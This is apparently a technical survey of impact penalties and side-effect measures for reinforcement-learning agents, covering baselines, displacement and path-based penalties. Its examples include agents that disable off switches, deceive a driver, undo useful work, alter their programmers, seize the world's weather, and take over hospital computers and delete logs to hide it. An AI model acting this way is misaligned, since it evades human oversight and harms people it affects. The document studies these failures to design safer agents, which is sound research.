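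Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains as well as losses can do more to stop an agent from making desirable changes than penalising losses alone. For example, an agent that repairs a lift makes new things possible for itself and everyone else in the building, but a penalty on all changes treats this like damage. For a cleaning robot that could never resist being switched off, penalising only losses is probably the better choice. For a system that could acquire resources or protect itself from its operators, penalising gains seems reasonable even if it prevents some useful improvements.

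### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Relative reachability and attainable utility were plausible formulas that worked in small tests. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues try to derive a measure from their argument that side effects get in the way of later activities. They imagine that an unknown second task will begin in whatever state the agent leaves behind, and they reward the agent for keeping that task achievable:

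r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)], where Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete that task from state s. D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before then, as if the task had a small chance of ending at every step. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely targets. Krakovna and colleagues expect these simple tasks to be sufficient because more complex ones often break down into them. For example, an agent that keeps each of two vases intact also preserves any task that needs both.

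Rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state is a special case in which the only possible future task is to return there, and any irreversible action makes that task impossible.

Without a baseline, this reward led the agent to take the sushi from the conveyor belt. The version with a baseline adds an imaginary second agent, which starts from the baseline state and heads for the same target. The real agent gets credit only when both have arrived, so the value of a future task becomes

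Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

Suppose γ is 0.99 and a future task would take 10 steps from the baseline state but 20 from the state the agent has created. The task would be worth 0.90 from the baseline and 0.82 from the agent's state, and the agent gets credit for the smaller value, 0.82. If the agent instead brings the target to within 5 steps, it still gets only 0.90, because the imaginary agent that starts from the baseline needs 10. The agent therefore gains nothing by making a task easier than it would be from the baseline.

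In an environment without chance events, the shortfall from 0.90 is exactly the term that relative reachability would contribute for that target. Krakovna and colleagues show that the two methods then create the same incentives. The derivation gives relative reachability a better justification, but it also suggests that the methods share a weakness, because the future-task reward does not count gains and so gives an agent no reason to leave its off switch alone.

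The 2020 experiments included a vase on the shortest path, the Box environment, and two puzzles in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. The coins disappear when the agent collects them, so every successful run involves irreversible actions. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode after training.

| Added reward | Vase | Box | Two boxes and two coins | Three boxes and three coins |
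| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return to the start helped only when the task required no irreversible action. The exact future-task method eliminated side effects wherever it could run, using a sample of only 10 possible future tasks. The neural network version could handle the largest puzzle, but it still pushed about one box per episode into an irreversible position, a third as many as an agent with no added reward.

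The way β was chosen makes these results more relevant to practice than those from 2018. Krakovna and colleagues did not tune it against a hidden score. For the exact method, they chose the highest value that still let the agent earn its full task reward, which a designer could do without knowing the side effects. However, the method depends on the choice of future tasks. Treating every state as an equally likely target is convenient in a grid world, but nobody would ever want most of the possible arrangements of a real kitchen.

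### Impact as a change in what can be achieved

In the essay *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Turner argues that people who call an event a big deal mean that it changes how well they can get what they want, so measures based on how different the world is capture the wrong thing. Rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach would be an enormous physical change, but it wouldn't affect anyone's plans. Someone who loses her keys can't get into her house, even though every object involved is still the same object.

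A commenter on the essay gives the example of a pile of money. Moving it from within its owner's reach to the moon matters a great deal to her, but then moving it much farther, to Alpha Centauri, makes no difference because she already couldn't get it back. Turner accepts that an event has to change something physically in order to matter, but most physical changes don't matter.

Another commenter objected that no agent compares complete physical descriptions of the world. The commenter argued that a useful agent's internal model already ignores the air it displaces and gives weight to people, if only because they might get in its way. The distance between two states in that model would therefore be a good measure of impact, with no extra work. But a model built for one task represents what matters to that task. A delivery robot's floor plan has to show where a vase is, but needn't show whether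 it is cracked.

Turning Turner's argument about what people can achieve directly into a penalty raises a further problem. An AI that tried to preserve what people *believe* they can achieve would have a reason to deceive them. In Turner's example, a person is about to realise that she is driving off a cliff. The realisation would lower her estimate of what she can achieve, so the AI would better meet its objective by distracting her. He concludes that the theory explains people's intuitions but is not yet precise enough to serve as an AI's objective.

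AUP avoids this problem by measuring what the agent could achieve, as a proxy for what people could achieve. But the two can differ. For example, a robot that can't arrange flowers scores 0 on the goal of putting flowers in a vase, whether or not the vase is broken. If that were the only goal in the set that involved the vase, the robot could break it without penalty, although its owner could no longer use it. The proxy works best when the agent and the people around it depend on the same things, such as energy, tools and space.

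### Comparing the probabilities of outcomes

Other measures compare how likely each outcome is with and without the agent, and use neither reachability nor goals. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest one based on detectability. A person who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace that anyone could find today presumably had a low impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal observer who receives random pieces of data about the future and tries to work out whether the AI was ever on. They measure impact by the proportion of the data the observer would need to become ten times more confident in one answer than the other. A small proportion means a large impact, so a designer would have to invert the number before using it as a penalty.

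Lindner and colleagues recommended measuring the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and in 2021 they knew of no method that did so. A measure from 2024 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

impact = Σₓ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the probability of outcome x when the agent responds to its actual situation. Q(x) is the probability of x when the agent instead gives a response it produced for another situation. The impact is zero if the two distributions are identical.

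For tasks that either succeed or fail, there is a minimum impact that the agent can't avoid. If it raises the success rate from q to p, the impact is at least

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, four of which count as success, and the agent raises the success rate from 50% to 75%. If it makes all four successful outcomes more likely in the same proportion, and leaves the four failures equally likely, its impact is about 0.13, the minimum for that success rate. If it puts the whole 75% on one successful outcome, its impact is about 1.17. The task didn't require the additional 1.04, so this excess is a natural measure of side effects.

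The measure was first tested on transformers that learned to steer a sequence of numbers towards certain values. These models had between 18,000 and 402,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The larger models had more impact, but their impact tended to be closer to the minimum needed for their success rate.

KL divergence ignores what the outcomes are. Changing a vase from whole to broken counts the same as changing it from red to blue if the probabilities change by the same amount. The measured impact is also infinite if the agent brings about an outcome that had no chance of happening otherwise, which may be what its designers built it to do.

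In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposes measuring how much the changes vary across a set of goals, whereas AUP averages them. He imagines applying the same decision-making procedure to each goal in turn and recording how much better it does than inaction. Gains of 2, 2 and 2 have the same average as gains of 4, 1 and 1, but their standard deviations are 0 and about 1.4. A low standard deviation means the procedure serves all the goals about equally well. Hubinger wants to detect procedures that are better at pursuing goals that are easy to specify, because their widespread use would shift the world towards those goals.

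This measures a property of the procedure and can't replace a penalty on the agent's actions. It also depends heavily on which goals are included. A commenter pointed out that no procedure can increase the number of perpetual motion machines, so including that goal would make even an impartial procedure look biased.

### How much a measure should know about good and bad

Lindner and colleagues argue that a deviation measure performs poorly if it can't tell good changes from bad ones. In their chemical plant example, such a measure can favour toxic waste over harmless oxygen. It also discourages unexpected benefits. If the plant's AI system found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, people would want it to do so, but the measure would penalise removing the gas.

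Lindner and colleagues see value-difference measures as a partial remedy, because a designer can choose goals that reflect what people care about. But the designer then has to specify those goals well enough to cover every situation, which is much the same problem as writing a complete reward function. They regard this problem as unsolved.

*Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* makes this point against impact measures in general. Hubinger argues that a penalty could make a training objective fully safe only if the penalty captured almost everything people care about. In that case, he doesn't see what it would add, since the designer could train the system on those values directly. Designers want an impact penalty in case they have got the system's values wrong, but a penalty that relies on the same account of human values is likely to be wrong in the same places.

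A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* was similarly concerned that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to know which changes have a high impact on people. Another replied that mistakes in a penalty may do less harm than mistakes in an objective, because an agent that maximises a slightly wrong goal may pursue the error to an extreme, while one that only has to preserve its ability to pursue a set of slightly wrong goals has no reason to push any of them that far.

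This reply is persuasive and weakens Hubinger's objection. The objection is strongest against a penalty that has to guarantee safety by itself, and the chemical plant needs much less than that. Its designer could add the goal of keeping fish alive in the river downstream. Toxic waste would make that goal harder to achieve and oxygen wouldn't, so the penalty would favour the harmless reaction, provided the designer gave the goal enough weight to compete with the plant's output. The measure would still miss any harm that affects none of the goals in the set, such as a smell that keeps the neighbours indoors.

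## Measuring displacement: how far the world ends up from the baseline

A baseline and a deviation measure together give the distance between the actual world and the baseline at a single step. A task takes many steps, so the designer still has to turn a series of distances into one penalty. Let dₜ be the distance after step t, and let N be the last step. *End displacement* is the distance at the end, whatever happened on the way:

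end displacement = d_N

*Running displacement* adds up the distances after every step:

running displacement = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N

Suppose a cleaning robot has a 20-step task. A state with a chair out of place is at distance 1 from the baseline, and a state with a broken vase is at distance 5.

| Behaviour | End displacement | Running displacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves the chair at step 5, puts it back at step 7 | 0 | 2 |
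| Moves the chair at step 5, puts it back at step 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Moves the chair at step 5 and leaves it | 1 | 16 |
| Breaks the vase at step 20 | 5 | 5 |

End displacement ranks the broken vase as the worst of the four. Running displacement multiplies the size of a change by how long the change lasts, so it ranks the vase well below a chair that stood in the wrong place for most of the task.

The usual formula produces running displacement even if the designer never chose it. The agent of Krakovna and colleagues loses β · d(sₜ₊₁, s′ₜ₊₁) at every step. With a starting state or inaction baseline, the total over the task is therefore β times the running displacement. (The stepwise baseline gives a path-based measure instead, because it charges each step only for its own change.)

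This makes the right β depend on the length of the task. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no end to the task, a permanent change made at the start incurs about a hundred times the penalty of the same change undone one step later. A β that suits a 20-step task may stop the agent from doing anything in a 2,000-step task. Running displacement also gives the agent a reason to delay lasting changes until late in the task, so that they are penalized for fewer steps.

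### Charging for increases in distance

A penalty on end displacement is simple to state but hard to learn from. If the agent receives it only at the end, it has to work out which of perhaps hundreds of actions was responsible. The designer can solve this by charging each step for the *increase* in distance:

charge for step t+1 = dₜ₊₁ − dₜ

Adding up these charges over the whole task gives

(d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (d_N − d_N₋₁) = d_N − d₀

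In this telescoping sum, every distance except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The agent normally starts at the baseline, so d₀ is zero and only the final distance remains.

For example, if the distances are 0, 2, 5, 5 and 1, the charges are 2, 3, 0 and −4. They add up to 1, the final distance, while the running displacement is 13. The charge of −4 is a refund to the agent for bringing the world back towards the baseline.

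*All's Well That Ends Well*, a 2022 workshop paper by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, presents distance-impact penalties with this property. They work with model-free algorithms, which learn from experience without a model that predicts what each action will do. In a range of grid worlds, the penalties prevented side effects and still let agents complete their tasks.

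The paper also proves necessary and sufficient conditions for the best policy to stay the same when the designer specifies the penalty wrongly, and it gives bounds on the error for optimal policies.

Some errors in measuring distance don't change which plan scores highest. Suppose plan A earns 10 points and ends at distance 1, while plan B earns 12 and ends at distance 4. With β = 2, A scores 10 − 2 = 8 and B scores 12 − 8 = 4. If each measured distance is off by no more than 0.9, the gap between the plans changes by at most 3.6, and A still scores higher. If A's distance is measured 1.1 too high and B's 1.1 too low, B scores higher. An error that adds the same amount to the distance of every possible final state never changes the ranking, however large it is. Errors about states along the way also cancel, which is an advantage over running displacement, where each one adds to the total.

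### The link with reward shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers used this cancellation long before anyone applied it to side effects. They often add extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise wait a long time for feedback, a practice called *reward shaping*.

Careless reward shaping can lead an agent away from its task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent riding a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, riding forward and back again earns a net 1 point, so the agent can earn more by circling forever than by reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported this behaviour in 1998 in an agent they had rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres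 around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such mistakes. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each move

γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

where γ is the discount factor. Riding away from the goal now loses what riding towards it gained. They proved that the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. The reason is that it lowers the long-term value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

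A penalty on increases in distance fits this pattern, with the potential equal to −β times the distance. (If the baseline changes over time, the state has to include the time.) Fitting the pattern seems to defeat the purpose of an impact penalty, which is to change what the agent does.

The theorem does not apply, however, when a task stops and the final state has a potential other than zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping rewards over a task of N steps and found that two terms survive:

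total with shaping = total without shaping + γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state, but it can affect where it finishes, so Φ(s_N) can change the best policy. In Grześ's example, one final state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With any discount factor above 10/99, the agent prefers the second. Grześ treats this as a fault and corrects it by setting the potential to zero wherever the task stops. In an impact penalty, the Φ(s_N) term is the entire penalty, −β · γ^N · d_N, so the same correction would remove it.

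The factor γ^N also weakens the penalty as the task gets longer. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a broken vase at distance 1 is 0.82β in a task of 20 steps, 0.37β in a task of 100, and about 0.00004β in a task of 1,000. If the task never ends and the distances are bounded, the penalty is zero.

The reason is that later rewards gradually cancel the penalty. The step that breaks the vase is penalized by 0.99β. On every later step the distance stays at 1, so the formula gives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the agent receives a reward of 0.01β for leaving the vase broken. Over an infinite future, the discounted sum of these rewards is exactly 0.99β.

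A designer can prevent this by leaving γ out of the charge and using dₜ₊₁ − dₜ even though the agent discounts its rewards. The distances then no longer cancel completely, and the discounted total, before multiplying by β, is

γ^(N−1) · d_N + (1 − γ) · (d₁ + γ · d₂ + … + γ^(N−2) · d_N₋₁)

The second part is a discounted running displacement multiplied by 1 − γ. In an endless task with γ = 0.99, breaking a vase on the first step now incurs the full penalty of β. Moving a chair on the first step also puts the world at distance 1 from the baseline, but the penalty is 0.01β if the robot puts the chair back one step later and about 0.5β if it puts it back after 69 steps.

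The 2020 work on future tasks used the same weights, and the total can be interpreted the same way here, as the expected end displacement of a task that has a 1% chance of stopping after each step. This is probably the most sensible version for an agent that works without a fixed end, since a penalty on end displacement alone needs an end at which to measure it.

### What displacement permits

End displacement doesn't penalize the agent for temporary changes. A robot can take every book off a shelf to dust it, and a software agent can copy a database into a temporary table, as long as the books are back and the table is deleted at the end. If the robot knocks over a plant pot, it can lower its penalty by standing the pot up and sweeping the floor. A designer who worries about lasting damage will want both this freedom and this incentive to clean up.

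Running displacement permits the same temporary changes, but the penalty grows the longer they last. Suppose a plumbing robot shuts off the water to a house. A penalty on end displacement gives it no reason to turn the water back on before the last step. With running displacement, every step without water adds to the penalty, so the robot has a reason to restore the water quickly, as the people in the house would want.

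### The vase on the conveyor belt

Because the penalty shrinks when the world returns to the baseline, an agent can also be led to undo its own useful work. Krakovna and colleagues built a second conveyor-belt environment to test for this kind of offsetting. The belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses no points for moving. The desired behaviour is to take the vase off and then stay put.

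The inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the agent did nothing and the vase broke. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the actual world contains an intact vase and the baseline world does not. The agent continues to lose points for this difference until the episode ends, unless it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, in which case it still keeps the 50 points.

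Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step in which the world differs from the baseline. If it rescues the vase with 16 steps left and then stays put, it finishes with 34 points. If it instead puts the vase back and the world matches the baseline again after 4 steps, it finishes with 46.

The experiment used the same learning algorithm and search over β as the sushi experiment. The table shows what the trained agents did with the vase under each penalty, including versions that count only losses and versions that count all changes.

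| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreachability, discounted | rescued | put back | rescued |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | rescued | rescued | rescued |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses | rescued | put back | rescued |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | rescued | put back | rescued |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses | rescued | rescued | rescued |
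| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | rescued | put back | rescued |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses | rescued | mixed | rescued |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | rescued | put back | rescued |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, so it almost always left the vase safe. Agents with the discounted unreachability or relative reachability penalty and the inaction baseline scored 0, so these penalties caused the damage they were supposed to prevent. The mixed result for attainable utility is weak evidence that this version is safer, because Krakovna and colleagues think it probably came from learning that had not fully converged.

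The starting state baseline succeeds because the vase was intact at the start, and a rescued vase is still intact. The same baseline led the agent to take the sushi away from the customer. In both environments it favours preserving whatever is on the belt, and nothing in it distinguishes the vase, which the agent should save, from the sushi, which it should leave for the customer.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* explains why undiscounted measures can avoid the problem. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so they don't penalize it and there is nothing to offset. The table shows that this holds only if the penalty ignores gains. Rescuing the vase makes states with an intact vase reachable, which they are not in the baseline world, and a penalty on all changes counts this gain.

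This complicates the choice between penalising only losses and penalising all changes. With the inaction baseline, penalising gains stopped the agent from disabling its off switch, but here it led the agent to break the vase. A designer who penalises gains to protect the off switch therefore also has to deal with offsetting.

The discounted measures fail because of a smaller penalty. From the state with the rescued vase, it takes a few extra steps to reach the states in which the vase is broken, and discounting counts this as a slight loss of reachability. The agent has already earned its reward and loses nothing by moving, so even a slight penalty is worth cancelling. If each step had taken a point from the agent, cancelling a small enough penalty would not have been worthwhile.

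Turner's post *Worrying about the Vase* attributes offsetting to symmetry. A distance that is the same in both directions gives equal penalties for breaking a vase and for preventing one from breaking. But symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because relative reachability that counts only losses is not symmetric and still produced offsetting when discounted. More generally, offsetting occurs because the agent receives the task reward once and keeps it, while the penalty depends on the later state of the world. The stepwise baseline removes this mismatch by applying the penalty for the rescue once, at the same step as the reward.

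### Cancelling a cure

Arbital gives a version with much higher stakes. An AI is told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, measured against a world in which it does nothing. The cure lowers the death rate, which is one of the quantities in the AI's model of the world. So after curing cancer, the AI acts to keep the annual number of deaths at what it would have been if the AI had done nothing.

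A more detailed measure might not help. If it tracks individual people instead of totals, the world closest to the baseline is one where the patients the AI cured die anyway. The AI would then complete the task by removing the cancer and lower the penalty by making sure the patients still die. A larger β does not help either, because the AI then gains more by cancelling the effects of the cure. If β is large enough, the AI will do nothing, which is safe but leaves the patients with cancer.

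A natural remedy is to exempt whatever follows from the completed task. This would allow effects the designers want, such as people surviving cancer and car owners noticing that their cars are now pink. But Yudkowsky points out on Arbital that this exempts too much. If the AI painted the cars with self-replicating machines, their further spread would also follow from the completed task. People can easily tell the two kinds of consequence apart because they know which one is bad, but the point of measuring impact was to avoid having to specify that.

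Yudkowsky considers a more abstract distinction, under which a penalty could exempt the consequences that most ways of doing the task have in common. If the task is to paint a car pink, the penalty would exempt the owner noticing, because almost any way of painting the car leads to that. It would still cover machines that consume the neighbourhood, because very few ways lead to them. He is unsure whether anyone can make "most ways" precise, or whether a precise version would avoid new problems.

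His more practical fallback is for the designers to list the few further effects they want, such as more people being alive and using more resources, and let the AI minimise all others. Alternatively, the impact measure could identify a plan's largest effects so that the operators can decide about them. Both options need some human judgement, but a short list of welcome effects seems much easier to write than a complete account of harm. For the cancer cure, the list would have to include the fall in the death rate and probably the fall in hospitals' income.

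### Controlling the world to cancel its own ripples

Yudkowsky also objects that a displacement penalty could give a powerful AI a reason to take control of almost everything. Suppose the penalty is the expected distance between all the particles in the world and where they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Any action disturbs the air slightly, and small disturbances grow in a chaotic system such as the weather. Stopping would not return the particles to where they would have been, so the AI would have to keep acting to keep the distance small.

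Arbital describes ways an AI could lower its measured impact by gaining power. It might spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected position. It might alter its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had ignored their request. While painting the cars, it might quietly set up a system to control the weather, so that its actions in the next task would no longer disturb it.

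A weaker AI with the same penalty would fail differently. If it can't control the weather, every action brings the same penalty, as in the chaotic environments described above. The AI might then cause a hurricane on purpose, because even a slight disturbance of the air would have been penalized as much. The penalty therefore doesn't deter the AI from changing weather it can't hold steady, and it gives the AI a reason to control the weather once it can.

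The objection seems decisive against a penalty on the positions of particles, but it is less convincing against other displacement penalties. Galactic-scale machinery is a huge departure from a world in which the AI did nothing. A penalty that adds up the displacement of every particle might still favour building it, because the machinery could hold more matter in place than it contains. If the penalty were equal to the largest single change, holding other matter in place would not offset the change made by building the machinery. If doing nothing brings no penalty and the task reward can't exceed 1, the AI would reject any plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designer then needs a measure that reliably assigns a penalty above 1 to building the machinery.

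Comparing probabilities instead of actual outcomes removes much of the remaining incentive, because nobody can predict which storms a small disturbance will cause. Yudkowsky worries that this would excuse too much, and asks whether an AI could release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. A measure that included the total number of poisonings would count the harm even if the AI couldn't predict who the victims would be. But some indirect effects are predictable, such as hospitals losing income after a cancer cure. An AI that foresees this can lower its penalty by finding the hospitals other patients.

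### Large excursions that leave no trace

An agent can also make an enormous change and reverse it before the end. Suppose a software agent has a week to finish a long calculation. It takes over every computer in a hospital for half an hour, runs the calculation and then restores each machine exactly. The end displacement is zero. The running displacement is about 0.3% of what it would have been if the agent had held the machines all week, so a valuable enough calculation would easily outweigh the penalty.

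A designer could instead penalize the largest distance reached at any step. Even a brief takeover would then incur a large penalty. But the agent would have no reason to give the computers back, because returning them would not lower the maximum. It could also make any further change without added penalty as long as the distance stayed below the earlier peak.

Displacement covers some of the risk. If there is a 1% chance that restoring the machines fails and leaves the world at distance 100, the expected end displacement is 1, and an agent that can predict the failure will take it into account. The agent may also have a reason to hide what it did. The hospital's activity logs and the staff's memories of the half hour are part of the final state, so deleting the logs could bring the world closer to the baseline. If a nurse could not open a patient's record during that time, the penalty counts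 the harm only if it leaves a lasting difference in something the deviation measure tracks.

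## Measuring along the path: adding up the impact of each step

An agent that takes over a hospital's computers for half an hour and then restores them ends with zero displacement. A path-based measure gives a different result, because it counts the takeover and the restoration as two changes and adds them together. At each step, the designer compares the actual state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step only. The sum of these comparisons is

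path-based sum = d(s₁; s₁⁽⁰⁾) + d(s₂; s₂⁽¹⁾) + … + d(s_N; s_N⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾)

where sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ is the stepwise inaction baseline.

The sum is easiest to interpret in a static world, where nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Doing nothing then leaves the state as it was, so the baseline for each step is simply the previous state:

path-based sum = d(s₁; s₀) + d(s₂; s₁) + … + d(s_N; s_N₋₁)

The path-based sum adds up the size of the change at each step, which gives the length of the path the world has travelled. Suppose a robot turns a heater's dial up by 2 marks, then up by 3, leaves it alone for a step and then turns it down by 4. The dial ends 1 mark from where it started, so the end displacement is 1, but the path-based sum is 2 + 3 + 0 + 4 = 9. A penalty on increases in distance from the start would subtract 4 for the last turn, while the path-based sum adds 4.

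The path-based sum can't be smaller than the end displacement, because of the triangle inequality. Going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly:

d(C; A) ≤ d(B; A) + d(C; B)

Applying this at every intermediate state gives d(s_N; s₀) ≤ path-based sum. The inequality also holds for attainable utility and relative reachability, even if they count only losses, because the net loss on any goal can't exceed the sum of the losses at each step. So in a static world, an agent that keeps its undiscounted path-based sum below some limit also keeps its end displacement below it. The reverse isn't true, as the hospital example shows.

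### How AUP adds up its penalty

Turner and colleagues describe AUP as penalising "distance traveled" in a space with one dimension for each goal. The agent's position in this space is the list of scores it could still achieve on those goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls this list an attainable-utility profile. The penalty for an action is the distance between the profile after that action and the profile after a no-op.

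Turner's first version of AUP applied this to whole plans. In his example, an agent plans to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. The table shows what the agent compares when calculating the penalty for each step.

| Step | Imagined plan without the step | Imagined plan with the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open the door | wait, wait, wait | open, wait, wait |
| Walk across the room | open, wait, wait | open, walk, wait |
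| Sit down | open, walk, wait | open, walk, sit |

At the end of each imagined plan, the agent estimates how well it could pursue each goal from there. The plan on the right of each row is also on the left of the next row, so the comparisons form a chain from waiting throughout to carrying out the whole plan.

Suppose the attainable score for one goal is 0.80 after waiting throughout, 0.70 after only opening the door, 0.75 after also walking across the room, and 0.72 after the whole plan. The penalties for the three steps are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, which add up to 0.18. Comparing the whole plan directly with waiting gives 0.08. By the triangle inequality, the sum can't be smaller than the direct comparison. This holds even if the room changes by itself, because all the imagined plans end at the same moment.

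### Why the total never falls

Turner proved that no later action can lower the accumulated penalty. Let Tₙ be the total after n steps and cₙ₊₁ the penalty for the next step. That penalty is a sum of absolute values with positive weights, so it is at least zero, and

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + cₙ₊₁ ≥ Tₙ

No action can lower the total penalty, and the no-op adds nothing to it. An agent that has rescued a vase from a conveyor belt therefore can't reduce its penalty by putting the vase back. The proof treats the earlier penalties as fixed, and it doesn't rule out an agent preparing in advance to make later penalties smaller.

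An agent that makes a new plan at every step also needs a record of its past penalties. Suppose a button works half the time, success is worth 1, and each press adds 0.1 to the penalty. One more press is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average, no matter how often the button has already failed. An agent that considers only the future will therefore keep pressing until the button works. If the first 20 presses fail, its total penalty will be 2, twice the value of success.

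Turner's solution was to subtract the past penalties only from plans that include some further action, so a plan to do nothing from now on carries no penalty. Subtracting them from every plan would lower the scores for pressing and stopping by the same amount, which would not change the agent's choice. Under Turner's rule, an agent that looks one press ahead compares 0.4 minus its past penalties with 0, so after four failures it has no reason to press again.

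This makes the penalty act somewhat like a cap on total impact, which can stop an agent partway through a job. An agent with 0.95 in past penalties would abandon a job worth 1 even if a final step with a penalty of 0.1 were certain to complete it. If the agent has taken a boiler apart, for example, leaving it that way may be worse than finishing the job.

### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

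Comparing states immediately after each action misses delayed effects. Suppose a robot moves a vase from a table to a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end and breaks two steps later. When the robot puts the vase down, it is intact in both the actual state and the baseline, so only its position differs. If the robot then does nothing, the baseline also has the vase on the belt, and the two states match at every later step, including when the vase breaks. The robot is penalized only for moving the vase, even though moving it caused it to break. When the environment changes on its own, the path-based sum can therefore be smaller than the end displacement.

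Inaction rollouts correct this by comparing predicted futures. The designer's model predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing more, starting once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the first prediction, so the penalty for the breakage applies when the robot puts the vase on the belt.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which the missed effect is much larger. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only goal in the set gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is still running. If the agent waits for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting hardly changes its attainable score. They calculate that the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is only 1. Comparing disabling the switch with being shut down gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the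 discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments.

The experiments showed the same difference. AUP with rollouts did not disable the off switch. A version that compared actions only one step ahead did, unless the penalty weight was above 1. At those weights, the agent also stopped trying to reach its goal in the other environments.

The designer must also decide which predicted moments to compare. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single moment. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step, giving less weight to later ones. For each state or goal x, they calculate a *rollout value*:

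RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · (Vₓ(s) + γ · Vₓ(I(s)) + γ² · Vₓ(I(I(s))) + …)

Here I(s) is the state that follows s if the agent does nothing, and Vₓ is the reachability of state x or the attainable score on goal x. The weights add up to 1. The penalty depends on the difference between the rollout values of the actual state and the baseline state.

Suppose each of the following effects changes one value by 1 while it lasts. The table shows how much each adds to the penalty under each method, with γ = 0.99.

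| Effect of the action | Single check after 9 steps | All future steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vase breaks after 2 steps | 1 | 0.98 |
| Vase breaks after 20 steps | 0 | 0.82 |
| Doorway is blocked from step 2 to step 5, then clears | 0 | 0.04 |
| Pipe bursts after 500 steps | 0 | 0.007 |

A single check is easier to compute, but it misses effects that appear later or have already faded. To catch effects that fade, Turner's first version of AUP made a second comparison immediately after the action and used the larger of the two penalties. Checking every step catches both kinds of effect, but discounting makes a slow disaster count for very little. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the length of the rollout made no difference as long as it covered the relevant events. That is easy to ensure in a 20-step episode, but outside a grid world the designer would have to guess how long the slowest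 important effect might take.

Rollouts also create a problem for agents that must keep acting to stay safe. A commenter on the online post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that an agent driving on a winding road can incur a penalty every time it turns the wheel. Each turn changes the predicted future, because without it the car would crash at that bend instead of reaching the next one. A road with 50 bends therefore produces 50 penalties, even if the agent drives perfectly.

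### Repairs earn nothing

A robot that moves a chair to mop under it has no reason to put the chair back if the return move adds to its penalty. Counting only losses removes the penalty for the return move but still gives the robot no reason to clean up. If it knocks over a plant pot, standing the pot up and cleaning up the soil doesn't increase the total penalty, but it doesn't reduce it either, and leaving the mess saves time.

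The consequences are worse when the agent has started something it must later stop. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika Krakovna, 2020) describes an agent driving along a straight road to a destination. Once it has accelerated, the car continues at the same speed unless the agent brakes. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The table shows the penalties with the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, counting a collision with the pedestrian as a change of 10 and ignoring the effects of the car's own movement.

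| | Drive on | Brake, counting all changes | Brake, counting only losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| At the red light | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 10 |

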